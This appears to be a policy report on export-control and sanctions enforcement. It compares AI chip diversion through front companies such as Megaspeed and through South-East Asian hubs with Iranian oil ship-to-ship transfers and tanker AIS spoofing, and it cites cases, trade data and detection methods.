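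A port official can easily check a ship's registration certificate, because governments tell the International Maritime Organization who may register ships on their behalf. The official can compare the certificate with that information or ask the government directly. A government's statement that it never registered a ship is much harder to dispute than a gap in the ship's AIS data. Exposure also has legal consequences, because a ship with no valid flag is stateless, and under the law of the sea any country's warship may stop and board it on the high seas.

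A front company in the chip trade is usually genuinely registered, so checking with the registrar shows that the company exists but not who controls it.

### Megaspeed's change of owner

Megaspeed's history shows how little a company register can reveal, even though nobody has proved that the firm diverted chips. No criminal charges against it were publicly known as of late November 2026.

The company was founded in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of the Chinese games company 7Road. Cotton (2025), a US senator, described 7Road to the commerce secretary as government-owned. In March 2023, the company was renamed Megaspeed and ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. That firm belonged to Alice Huang, whose Chinese name is Huang Le, and she became Megaspeed's managing director the same month. In November, Swiftdata, a Singapore company only weeks old, acquired all of Megaspeed's shares,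 according to company filings reviewed in Liang (2026), *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*.

The timing of the transfer has attracted the most suspicion. The Council on Foreign Relations, citing *The New York Times*, places it three weeks after BIS tightened its rules on Chinese-headquartered companies. BIS announced the change on 17 October 2023 and it took effect a month later, so Megaspeed apparently changed hands between those two dates. Four days after the transfer, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Suppliers could then treat it as a Singapore company with a Singapore parent and ship to it without a licence.

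Liang visited Swiftdata's registered address and found an interior design firm, whose co-founder did not know of Swiftdata or Megaspeed. The design firm and Swiftdata share a company secretary, so the address could be an administrative shortcut or an error. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, looked further up the ownership chain and found owners who "may have ties" to China. That falls well short of showing that a Chinese company was Megaspeed's ultimate parent.

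The register is unreliable even about who ran the company. It shows Alice Huang leaving as managing director in November 2023. But US agents interviewed her as chief executive 19 months later, in June 2025, according to a joint statement from the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026).

Accounts of Alice Huang's importance at Megaspeed still differ. The company says she has had no role since August 2025, and the Singapore authorities say she played down her position, according to *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (Constantin, 2026). Nvidia's general counsel, by contrast, reportedly told a White House official that she was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she made out.

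### Megaspeed's money and its chips

Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. That would have bought 228 H100 chips at $25,000 each, enough to fill fewer than 30 servers. The company had $33 million in assets and $23 million in liabilities, leaving about $10 million in equity.

A year later its assets had reached almost $3 billion, with liabilities of about the same size. Revenue rose from zero to $294 million, and the company lost $20 million after tax, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). That loss would have wiped out the $10 million unless the owner added more, so other people's money must have paid for nearly all of the assets.

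Much of Megaspeed's money seems to have come from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Reuters reviewed internal records of about $13.3 billion in Megaspeed deals from 2024 and 2025. Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex Enterprise Solutions, appears often in these records, with billions of dollars in refundable deposits and agreements for Blackwell-based computing capacity until 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The $13.3 billion total combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it doesn't measure chip purchases and may count the same money more than once. About $300 million of it consists of agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries.

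Imports are a better measure. C4ADS puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025, and press reports describe the company as Nvidia's largest buyer in South-East Asia. There is also evidence of real data centres. *MegaSpeed*, a review for SemiAnalysis by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, tracks a "massive buildout" in Malaysia and names Alibaba as the main customer. The reviewers could not get access to any Megaspeed cloud service to test it. This need not be suspicious, since a company that had promised all its capacity to one customer would have none to offer a reviewer.

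The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. In June, the same month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "do not sell" list, BIS agents carried out an end-use check with the Singapore authorities. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

Nvidia says its ban on sales and shipments has remained in place since then, except for parts and replacements that the Commerce Department allowed. Yet Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, a newer Blackwell model, in November 2025. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports both accounts. So many chips, at about $45,000 each, seem unlikely to have been replacement parts. Nvidia may still have kept to its ban if the chips came from one of its customers, such as Aivres.

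Nvidia has only partly accounted for the 50,000 or so chips missing from its count of Megaspeed's hardware. In December 2025 it told Bloomberg it had checked more warehouses and found the missing equipment there, but gave no number. It had also told Washington that it visited eight data centre operators, two of which told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware.

Both companies reject the smuggling claims. Nvidia says they were "thoroughly investigated and debunked" in 2025. Megaspeed says BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of violations, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). The American authorities have not confirmed that account. In their November statement, they described an open criminal investigation and made no finding.

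A week later, BIS added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four related firms to its Entity List. American and foreign suppliers need a licence to send US-controlled goods to a listed firm, and BIS usually refuses. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS based the decision on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not state that any had occurred. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted controlled chips.

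The known facts fit more than one explanation. Megaspeed may have been an ordinary cloud company that built data centres for one large Chinese tenant, which suppliers then understood to be legal. The Alibaba contracts fit that explanation. It may instead have been under Chinese control all along. The timing of the share transfer and Alice Huang's continued role both suggest this, though founders often stay on after selling a business. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, suppliers needed licences even if every chip is still in Malaysia.

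Physical diversion to China is a separate allegation, supported mainly by the missing chips. Bloomberg also reported that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). That would connect her to controlled chips in China, but it doesn't establish that the chips came from Megaspeed.

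### The property firm in Florida

Janford Realtor is a much smaller and cruder case. Prosecutors in Tampa allege that the firm acted as the buyer for Nvidia chips bound for China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that, despite its name, the firm had never completed a property deal. The indictment, which the Justice Department announced in November 2025, describes about 400 A100 chips that reached China and nearly $3.9 million in payments from there.

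As with Aivres, a US seller needed no export licence to supply Janford, so the alleged crime began when the chips left the country. Border checks therefore came late, and the seller had the best early chance to notice something wrong, since an estate agency was ordering data-centre chips. A search of property records could have shown that the agency had never sold a house.

### How well the warning signs work

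Officials publish lists of warning signs for both shipping and chip exports. A 2020 shipping advisory from OFAC, the State Department and the Coast Guard lists false flags, frequent changes of flag, altered ship identities and needlessly complex ownership. BIS gives exporters a standing list of red flags, including a customer with little or no business background, a product that doesn't suit the buyer's line of business, and an offer to pay cash for something expensive that buyers normally finance. In May 2025 BIS added advice specific to AI chips, asking sellers to check whether a new customer was formed after the controls began in October 2022, who owns it, and whether its data centre has enough power to run the chips.

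Britain's National Crime Agency published a similar list for banks and shipping firms in November 2025. Its warning signs, as summarised by the law firm Steptoe, include young companies with no operating history, shared addresses and directors, rapid growth without a track record, sudden changes of name or affiliation, and prestigious offices that may be for show. The agency had oil and other commodities in mind, but much of the description fits Megaspeed. The company's office is in a tower in Singapore's financial district, where a reporter saw no activity on a visit in October 2025, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026).

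Much of this profile also fits honest companies. CoreWeave, now one of the largest American companies renting out AI chips, started in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner under another name. Its revenue rose from $16 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024. It borrowed heavily to buy Nvidia chips, and Microsoft alone supplied 62 percent of its 2024 revenue. A seller who refused every young company with a new line of business, large debts and one dominant client would have turned CoreWeave away.

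Secrecy is common among legitimate buyers too. Hunterbrook's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* connects Meta to a data centre project in the name of an obscure company called DB Stu. The same person had set up DB Stu and a confirmed Meta subsidiary on the same day, and a corporate middleman from other Meta projects appeared in the filings. Bickett used the same technique to uncover a hidden owner in Hong Kong, but Meta's reason for hiding had nothing to do with sanctions.

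Shared directors are even weaker evidence in Singapore, where every company must have a resident director and a company secretary, and firms sell both services to foreign clients. If Megaspeed and its parent shared a local director and a secretary, that would not be suspicious by itself. Megaspeed's clean audit opinions are equally weak evidence in its favour, because auditors check whether accounts give a fair picture of a company's finances, not where its chips are or whether a customer's real business is what it claims.

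A buyer's stated line of business is more useful to a seller who can check it against records. Games companies and cryptocurrency miners already buy or run graphics chips, so a move into cloud computing is plausible. A property company might also have a reason to fit out a data centre, but if it has never completed a deal, it has no property business that would explain the order. Piraclinos's fertiliser business doesn't explain its trade either, because fertiliser sellers don't normally export integrated circuits.

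The value of a warning sign depends on how much more common it is among fronts than among honest firms. Suppose there are 1,000 new cloud companies and 50 of them are fronts. If 90 percent of the fronts and 60 percent of the honest firms are less than two years old, a search for companies under that age finds 45 fronts and 570 honest firms, so only about 7 percent of the results are fronts.

If 30 percent of the fronts changed owner in the month after a new rule, compared with 1 percent of the honest firms, a search for that pattern would find 15 fronts and 9 or 10 honest firms. About 60 percent of the results would be fronts, but the search would miss 35 of the 50. These numbers are invented, but they show why the date of Megaspeed's share transfer deserves more weight than the company's age or debts, and why a seller can't rely on the timing of a transfer alone.

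A suspiciously timed transfer can still be lawful. Many Chinese firms have set up in Singapore to reduce their exposure to tensions with Washington, which critics call "Singapore-washing". If control really moves to someone outside China, the company has done what the rule requires. Investigators therefore need to find out whether the people giving instructions changed along with the shareholders. Bank mandates, emails and interviews are more likely to show this than a company register.

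### Ownership rules and headquarters rules

The law has two main ways of looking past the company on the invoice, and they catch different firms.

An ownership rule starts with a list of named parties. OFAC's fifty-percent rule adds up the shares that all designated parties hold in a company, directly or through other companies, and blocks the company if the total is at least 50 percent. If one designated party owns 30 percent and another owns 25 percent, the total is 55 percent and the company is blocked, even if OFAC doesn't know it exists.

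BIS adopted the same threshold for its Entity List in September 2025, in a rule modelled on the Treasury's practice (Federal Register, 2025). The rule was in force for about six weeks before a second notice (Federal Register, 2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. BIS seems to have extended the suspension, since PRIA's *U.S. Blacklists 32 Firms from China, India Over Security Fears* refers to a 2026 notice whose title begins "Extension of the". Without the rule, an Entity List entry doesn't automatically cover the listed firm's subsidiaries, which probably explains why BIS named seven companies separately in the Megaspeed case.

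The headquarters rule for chips doesn't depend on a list, so it covers thousands of Chinese firms and foreign subsidiaries that BIS has never investigated. It doesn't cover a company from Turkey or the United Arab Emirates, even if that company is on a list. The table compares the two tests, assuming both are in force.

| Buyer in Singapore | Ownership rule | Headquarters rule |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary of an unlisted Chinese company | Not caught | Caught |
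| Subsidiary of a listed Chinese company | Caught | Caught |
| Company with a listed Turkish firm as majority owner | Caught | Not caught |
| Company with a nominee who holds the shares for a Chinese firm | Depends on finding the real owner, and on whether that owner is listed | Depends on finding the real owner |

The shipping record is most relevant to the last row. A nominee doesn't change who must obtain a licence, but it hides information the seller and the enforcer need to apply the rule. Lowering the ownership threshold from 50 percent to 25 would make little difference, because the nominee appears to own everything.

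Neither test would have stopped sales to Megaspeed if applied only to its paperwork. Its parent was not on the Entity List until November 2026, and both companies had their registered offices in Singapore. An ownership rule would not have covered a hidden Chinese owner that BIS had never listed. The headquarters rule could apply to such an owner, but only after investigators had found it.

BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access deals with the problem by relying less on ownership. For most buyers in the five countries it singles out, location alone is now enough to require a licence. A seller can no longer ship billions of dollars of chips to a company like Megaspeed just because it is registered in Singapore. Ownership still matters for the exemption for buyers headquartered in the United States. Officials reviewing an application also still have to work out who the customer is, but they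 can now try to do so before the chips leave.

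## Following goods through transshipment hubs

Even when a buyer's address is real, the goods may not stay there. Oil and chips often pass through a transshipment hub, a port or country where goods change carrier, papers or owner on the way to somewhere else. Singapore and Malaysia are hubs for both, and most of the trade through them is lawful.

Smugglers benefit from that lawful trade because illicit cargo looks much like the legal cargo around it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts American cloud companies' investment in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion, so a crate of servers at a Malaysian airport is an ordinary sight. A trader in a hub can also buy the cargo and issue a new invoice, and officials at the final port may never see the old one.

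Local law may not forbid the onward trip either. US export controls still apply to a chip abroad, so a Malaysian company needs an American licence to send one on to China, but Malaysian customs officers enforce Malaysian law.

Sometimes goods are billed through a hub without ever passing through it. In February 2025 a Singapore minister told parliament that goods physically delivered in Singapore made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The other products that Nvidia billed to companies in Singapore never entered the country. Singapore's share of Nvidia's invoices is therefore a poor guide to how many chips are there.

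### Oil transfers off Malaysia

The main meeting place for tankers carrying Iranian oil is the Eastern Outer Port Limits, an area about 70 kilometres off Johor, in southern Malaysia, next to Indonesia's Riau Islands. *Malaysia says it can do little to stop Iranian-linked oil transfers* (Ng, 2026) reports that United Against Nuclear Iran (UANI), an American advocacy group, used satellite images to count 42 transfers of Iranian oil there between 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and mid-May.

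UANI campaigns for tougher sanctions on Iran, but commercial trackers describe the same trade. The analytics firm Kpler estimated that China imported more than 57 million tonnes of Iranian or suspected Iranian crude in the first ten months of 2025. About nine-tenths of it changed ships at sea, according to Baird Maritime's *Are surging Chinese imports of Indonesia oil rebranded Iranian crude?*

In late July 2026, 24.4 million barrels of Iranian crude, about 12 supertankers' worth, were on the water in Asia, with the largest cluster off Malaysia. Bloomberg's *Iranian Oil Hoard Swells Off Malaysia on Weak Chinese Demand* (2026) attributes the build-up to poor profits at China's small refineries, which had cut their purchases. A crowded anchorage can therefore result from buyers purchasing less rather than from more oil getting through.

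Malaysia says it can do little about the transfers because they usually take place in international waters. The transfer area is inside Malaysia's exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles from the coast. A coastal state has rights over fish and minerals there and can regulate pollution, but foreign ships keep their freedom of navigation. UANI argues that Malaysia could use its environmental powers to demand advance notice and proof of insurance, and could stop local firms from servicing the ships. The ships pay fees to entities in Malaysia, according to Lui (2025), a reporter at the energy-price publisher Argus, so some local businesses have a reason to resist.

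### Malaysia's crackdown

In July 2025 the Malaysian government promised to fully enforce its rules against unauthorised transfers. It closed the anchorage, required ships to get approval for an anchoring plan and told crews to keep AIS on, according to The Maritime Executive's *Malaysia closes anchorage to curtail illegal anchoring and STS activity*. On 19 August, Lui found 84 ships still anchored there with AIS on, 52 of them under sanctions. The count excluded ships that had switched AIS off.

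A patrol boat caught two sanctioned tankers transferring oil off Penang, Malaysia, on 30 January 2026. The authorities first announced they were seizing the cargo, then released both ships on a bond of $76,000, the maximum fine for an unauthorised transfer. The Maritime Executive's *Malaysia Lets Tankers in Iran-China STS Oil Transfer Off with a Fine* (2026) values the oil at $129 million, so the bond was about 0.06% of the cargo's value. An adviser to United Against Nuclear Iran later reported that one of the ships was transferring suspected Iranian oil again in May, off Johor.

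The case also weakens the claim that Malaysia lacks jurisdiction. Its maritime agency said the Penang transfer took place in territorial waters, but The Maritime Executive places it 24 nautical miles offshore, twice the usual width of a territorial sea. If the second account is right, Malaysia has already acted against a transfer in its economic zone.

New regulations in 2026 made that power more explicit. From 11 September, Malaysia banned anchoring in a "marine sensitive area" near Singapore and required written permission for cargo transfers. It also barred oil tankers more than 300 metres long and 40 metres wide, which should exclude full-size supertankers. FleetLeaks' *Malaysia Detains Vessel for Unauthorized Ship-to-Ship Transfer* (2026) reports that a ship that anchored and transferred cargo there two days after the rules took effect was detained for about a month. It does not indicate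 that the cargo was sanctioned.

Detention may deter owners more than the fine does. If a large tanker earns $50,000 a day, a month's detention costs its owner $1.5 million, about twenty times the Penang bond. The new regulations allow bonds of up to 1 million ringgit, or roughly $250,000, according to the lawyer Sarah Aida binti Mohammad Ali in *A snapshot of the Exclusive Economic Zone Regulations 2026*.

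There are still limits to what the agency will do. In December 2026 it said the Tirex, which the press had called a "zombie ship", was in international waters and had freedom of navigation (Nantha Kumar, 2026, *MMEA*).

### From Malaysian oil to Indonesian oil

The crackdown changed the oil's declared origin more than its route. Chinese customs records already showed more Malaysian crude than Malaysia produces, and in 2025 Indonesia also began to appear as a large supplier. The annual figures below, in barrels a day, come from *Where China Gets Its Oil*, an analysis by Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. The March 2026 figures, in the same unit, come from Reuters' *China's March oil imports from Russia rise 14% y/y* (2026).

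| Period | Recorded as Malaysian | Recorded as Indonesian |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.4 million | Under 3,000 |
| 2025 | 1.3 million | 291,000 |
| March 2026 | 1.21 million | 1.31 million |

Indonesia can't be the source of that much oil. It imports more than it exports, and its crude exports to all countries averaged 73,000 barrels a day in 2024. The March 2026 figure is about 18 times that. Indonesia's customs office recorded only 25,000 tonnes of crude going to China between January and September 2025, while China recorded 9.81 million tonnes arriving from Indonesia by the end of October.

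Traders told Reuters in November 2025 that some banks had begun rejecting documents that listed Malaysia as the origin. They also pointed to Malaysia's July announcement. But an analyst at the consultancy Energy Aspects said most transfers of Iranian crude bound for China were still taking place off Malaysia, and UANI estimated in February 2026 that transfers there had doubled over the previous year.

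Lui had reported that the transfers might shift to Nipah and Karimun, in Indonesia's Riau Islands. Some may have moved there since, but a new origin on a customs form is not evidence that they did. An enforcer who watched only Malaysian paperwork would have seen a large fall in March 2026 and might have attributed it to the crackdown.

The banks' reaction shows that pressure on a hub can come from outside its government. US Treasury officials tried this again in November 2026, when they visited Singapore and Malaysia and urged local banks and law firms to watch for Iranian front companies. Both countries apply UN sanctions on Iran, according to MarineLink's *US Treasury Urges Singapore, Malaysia of Compliance With Iran Sanctions* (2026), but the US also wants them to help with its own sanctions.

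### Chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia

The best public evidence of chips moving through transshipment hubs is a September 2026 study by C4ADS, which combined Chinese government records, regional trade data and company records. The trade data contained 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong or mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s.

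The chips appear by name in these records, which suggests that some exporters saw no need to hide them from local customs. A few of the 50 may not be diversions, for example if a shipper entered the wrong model or returned a faulty board for repair.

C4ADS also looked for the chips at their destination by searching Chinese procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 (*AI Chips Fact Sheet*, 2026). Universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, often in large orders that included many other products. The sellers had no Nvidia credentials, and most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. The contracts are good evidence that restricted chips reached these buyers, but they may not show which countries the chips passed through.

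At $18,000 to $25,000 per H100-equivalent, $13.4 million would buy about 540 to 740 of them, or around 0.1 percent of the 660,000 smuggled in Epoch AI's median estimate. The study establishes that the route exists, but enforcers can't tell from it whether the route carries 1 percent of the smuggled chips or half of them.

Other searches of trade records have found sales ranging from a handful of servers to a large business. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) identified six shipments worth $642,060. A Mumbai pharmaceutical company reportedly sold more than 1,000 Dell servers with H100s to Russian buyers between April and August 2024. GZERO Media's *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia* notes that India isn't bound by US sanctions, which left Washington with no obvious way to act against the seller.

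### The Singapore fraud case

Singapore has shown how a hub can prosecute the onward trade without adopting American export controls. Its investigation began with an anonymous tip about servers going to Malaysia that might contain Nvidia chips. Malay Mail (2025) reported that the case had an estimated value of $390 million. By mid-November 2026, prosecutors had charged five people and six companies.

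Most of the charges concern what buyers told suppliers. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that three officers of the Aperia group deceived Dell, Supermicro and the Taiwanese manufacturer Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 by telling them that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. A fourth defendant allegedly told Supermicro that his company would keep its servers and lease them out.

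The fifth defendant, charged on 13 November 2026, was an officer of two companies that allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) reports that he is charged with consenting to money laundering by the two companies. Courts have yet to test these allegations.

None of the charges that police have described is for violating export controls. Singapore's own controls mostly follow international agreements and UN sanctions, but lying to a supplier is fraud under Singapore law wherever the goods go next. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison. Police have also barred the sale of a house worth about 55 million Singapore dollars, which they allege one defendant bought partly with the proceeds.

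This approach makes the case easier to prove because prosecutors have to show that Aperia's statements about the end user were false and dishonest, but don't have to trace each server to China. It works only if the supplier asked who would use the servers and kept the answer. A signed end-user statement is therefore useful to American officials even where US law has little force, because it can make diversion a crime that the hub already prosecutes.

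Malaysia's oil rules work in a similar way, since the Penang tankers had to post a bond for an unauthorised transfer, not for carrying Iranian crude. But the penalties are very different, and a possible prison sentence is a much greater threat to a trader than a $76,000 fine.

### American cases with a hub on the papers

US prosecutors can charge an illegal export, but one routed through a hub may look lawful when it leaves. In a Los Angeles case, they allege that ALX Solutions sent at least 21 shipments bound for China to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia between October 2022 and July 2025. Neither destination required a licence for the chips then, according to EconoTimes, so officials had no reason to stop the shipments based on their stated destination.

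Payment records helped expose the alleged scheme. Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025) reports that the forwarders never paid ALX for the goods it had addressed to them. Freight forwarders arrange transport and rarely need data-centre chips themselves, so BIS has long told exporters to be suspicious when one is listed as the final recipient. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested* adds that ALX was founded shortly after the licence requirement began.

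A Houston investigation called Operation Gatekeeper has produced guilty pleas. In October 2024 Hao Global paid Lenovo $10.8 million for 60 circuit boards, each designed to connect up to eight H100s. Hao Global's owner told Lenovo that the end user was in the United States, but the buyer was in Shenzhen. According to The Wire China, a courier flew the boards from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong. CyberScoop reports that the money came from Chinese sources through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. A bank in any of those countries might therefore have noticed signs of the scheme that customs missed.

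Prosecutors in the same investigation accuse a New York man of hiring workers to replace Nvidia labels with ones naming a made-up company, "SANDKYAN". They brought the case in Houston, but the relabelling allegedly happened in New Jersey. An undercover agent watched it in a warehouse there on 12 May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The New York man has not been reported as pleading guilty. The alleged relabelling took place before the goods reached any hub, so checks in Singapore or Malaysia would have started with boxes that already carried false names.

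Since the November 2026 rule, most exporters have had to apply for a licence even when they name Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, but officials still have to check whether the description of the goods and the recipient is true.

### Trackers in shipments

In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge of the practice, that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips they thought were likely to be diverted to China. US agents had used trackers on other controlled exports, including aircraft parts, for decades.

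A tracker moves with the goods when they change owner or carrier, so it can connect a shipment's old papers with its new ones. Unlike AIS, it doesn't depend on a crew reporting its own position. Tracker data is therefore useful evidence against a particular network. But agents choose shipments they already suspect, so even a high rate of diversion among tracked shipments would be a poor guide to the rest of the trade.

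### What the hubs changed for chips

Malaysia went furthest when, on 14 July 2025, its trade ministry ordered exporters to give at least 30 days' notice before sending certain advanced chips abroad, including chips only passing through the country. The ministry can then require a permit, and applicants must supply a re-export licence from the chips' country of origin. For American chips, this makes the US licence part of Malaysia's own permit process.

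The duty applies only when an exporter knows or has reason to suspect that the chips may support weapons of mass destruction or will go to a party involved with such weapons, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. A sale to an ordinary Chinese technology company that wants to train a chatbot might not meet that test, even though it would need an American licence. The firm says it is unclear how closely the ministry will examine such sales.

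Malaysia can still act under ordinary customs law, because a false declaration is an offence whatever the servers are for. It has intercepted a $12.2 million shipment of servers that was allegedly falsely declared.

Singapore issued an advisory in April 2025 instead of a new control. It told companies not to use their links with Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, and encouraged them to screen end users and look for abnormal shipping routes. WorldECR's *Singapore warns against chip export control circumvention amid regional concerns* (2025) calls the warning unprecedented. The advisory's legal force comes from existing offences such as fraud.

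Thailand has had less public attention, though DIGITIMES named it with Malaysia in July 2025 as a common stop for chips on their way to China. Swarajya, an Indian magazine, reported around the same time that Washington might soon restrict exports to Thailand. The restriction came in November 2026. Thailand does not seem to have issued a directive like Malaysia's, so for now the main new check happens before chips leave for Thailand.

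All three governments also face the ownership problem that Megaspeed illustrates. Regulators in South-East Asia often lack reliable, current information on who controls a company, according to Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*. A permit officer in Kuala Lumpur may be even less likely than BIS to find a hidden Chinese parent company.

It is unclear whether smugglers changed their routes after these measures, because nobody seems to have published a before-and-after count for chips like the one Chinese customs data provide for oil. C4ADS groups shipments from 2023 to 2025, and most of that period came before Malaysia's directive. Vietnam and India appear in its findings but not among the five countries in the November rule, so investigators could sensibly check their server trade for a sudden rise. Exports from either country to China still need an American licence.

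### Watching crates instead of tankers

The physical methods used to track oil shipments work poorly for chips. The Penang tankers were transferring about two million barrels of oil, which weigh around 270,000 tonnes. The order for 2,400 H100s that CNAS described was worth nearly as much, at $120 million, but would fit in 300 servers. Nvidia's eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the order would weigh about 39 tonnes, less than one large cargo plane can carry. No satellite could identify it, and the handover could take place in any warehouse.

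The lessons about paperwork apply better to chips. Indonesian oil replaced Malaysian oil in Chinese records within months, although most of the transfers still took place in the same locations. If Malaysia's recorded server exports to China fell, BIS would need to check neighbouring countries' figures before concluding that diversion had fallen too. It would also need evidence from banks and suppliers, whose records exposed the alleged ALX scheme and support the Singapore charges.

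Hub governments are also more likely to act when diversion breaks their own laws. Washington can help by making suppliers collect specific end-user statements and share them with the hub's police. But the Penang case suggests that a fine won't stop traders if they can treat it as a small cost of doing business, though losing the goods might.

Officials who miss a shipment of chips in a hub also have a better chance of finding it at its destination than they would with oil. Little remains of a cargo of crude once a refinery has processed it, but a server may run for years in one data centre, and its parts have serial numbers that the maker can compare with its sales records.

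## Catching ships that report a false position

The simplest way to locate a chip would be to ask its owner. Shipping has relied on similar self-reporting for about two decades, because the Automatic Identification System (AIS) broadcasts whatever position and identity a ship supplies, so sanctions investigators have had to work out which broadcasts are accurate.

### Silence, false positions and borrowed identities

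A crew can hide a voyage by switching off the ship's transponder or by broadcasting a false position or another ship's identity. Switching off the transponder leaves a gap in the track that anyone watching can notice. A false position produces a track that looks complete but runs through the wrong waters. If the crew uses another ship's identity, the position may be accurate, but tracking services record it under that ship's name.

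After the United States began seizing tankers off Venezuela in December 2025, at least 16 others fled the coast. Twelve turned off their transponders and four broadcast false names and positions, according to MIR Online's *Seen But Not Stopped*. In other sanctioned trades, broadcasting false positions (spoofing) had already become more common than turning transponders off. A partner at the ship-tracking company Pole Star Global called spoofing "the mode, not the exception" at a 2024 industry discussion, recorded in GTR's *Emerging threats*.

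S&P Global's *Maritime State of Play Report* (2023) distinguishes between a ship's digital identity, which it broadcasts, its registered identity, which is its entry under an IMO number, and its physical identity, which includes its dimensions, deck layout and markings. Investigators look for a mismatch among the three to catch ships using borrowed identities.

The register may show that a broadcast IMO number belongs to a ship that no longer exists. According to Lloyd's List's *Tanker identity theft cases have risen dramatically this year* (2025), the numbers of 46 scrapped tankers were in active use, up from 19 a year earlier. Lloyd's List Intelligence's *The Secret Lives of the Shadow Fleet* (2026) reports that ships also broadcast invented numbers and those of working tankers or ships still under construction. A working tanker's number is eventually broadcast from two places at once,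 and a shipyard can confirm that an unfinished hull has never sailed.

FleetLeaks' *Putin's Shadow Fleet Maneuvers Emerge in British Isles Water* (2026) reports that a tanker carrying sanctioned Russian oil swapped broadcast identities with a fishing vessel as they passed each other off the British Isles. The swap is hard to see on a tracking website, but a satellite image would show that the ship identifying itself as the fishing vessel is far longer than it should be.

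### A system built to prevent collisions

AIS works well for its original purpose because ships normally benefit from reporting their positions honestly. A captain who reports a false position in a busy strait risks a collision. The designers therefore had little reason to require proof of a ship's position, and AIS messages contain none. Sanctions gave some shipowners a financial reason to report false positions.

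Even an honest crew can broadcast a false position, because civilian GPS signals are usually unencrypted and unauthenticated (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026, *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*). A transmitter on shore can overpower the real signals with stronger fake ones, and every ship in range may then calculate and broadcast the wrong position. In May 2025, the 75,000-ton container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea after this kind of interference and stayed there for more than five weeks.

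### How common false reports are

Lloyd's List Intelligence, which sells ship-tracking data, found more than 50 tankers a month falsifying their positions off Malaysia to disguise transfers of oil bound for China. An AIS-only count of ships at the anchorage, like the one Argus published in August 2025, would miss any that broadcast a position elsewhere.

A ship can also report a false position to make its cargo appear to come from a legitimate source. At least 14 tankers that the US Treasury designated in December 2025 had broadcast false calls at Khor al Zubair, an Iraqi port, earlier that year. Lloyd's List Intelligence estimates that nearly half of all voyages to the port that appeared on AIS in the first half of 2025 were probably simulated. Ships in the region commonly use this tactic to hide that they loaded Iranian oil.

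Counts of false flags are larger but measure something else:

- The IMO has identified 587 vessels of all types flying false flags, as Schuler (2026), in *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*, reports.
- The maritime-data company Windward counted 290 tankers broadcasting fraudulent flags in the first quarter of 2026, according to Windward's *Top Geopolitical Risks Q1 2026* (2026), and 275 in the second, according to Windward (2026).
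- Kpler classed 354 ships as at risk of using false flags in October 2026, up from 157 in November 2025, according to FleetLeaks' *Maritime Risk Soars* (2026).

Kpler's count more than doubled in under a year, while Windward's fell slightly between two quarters. The counts cover different ships and periods, so both could be right. But both companies sell services for finding ships that report false positions, and outsiders can't easily repeat their counts.

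### Noticing an impossible track

Analysts usually start with the AIS data. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues looked for unusually long gaps in it when they sorted the world's tankers into groups. A false position leaves no gap, so analysts look instead for movement that a real ship couldn't make.

Raymaker and colleagues automated the detection of false positions for more than 367,000 vessels, using data from late November 2024 to early February 2025. Their program predicts each ship's next position from its earlier course and speed, using a standard navigation method called a Kalman filter. It flags a report if the position is on land or more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, or if the speed is above 60 knots.

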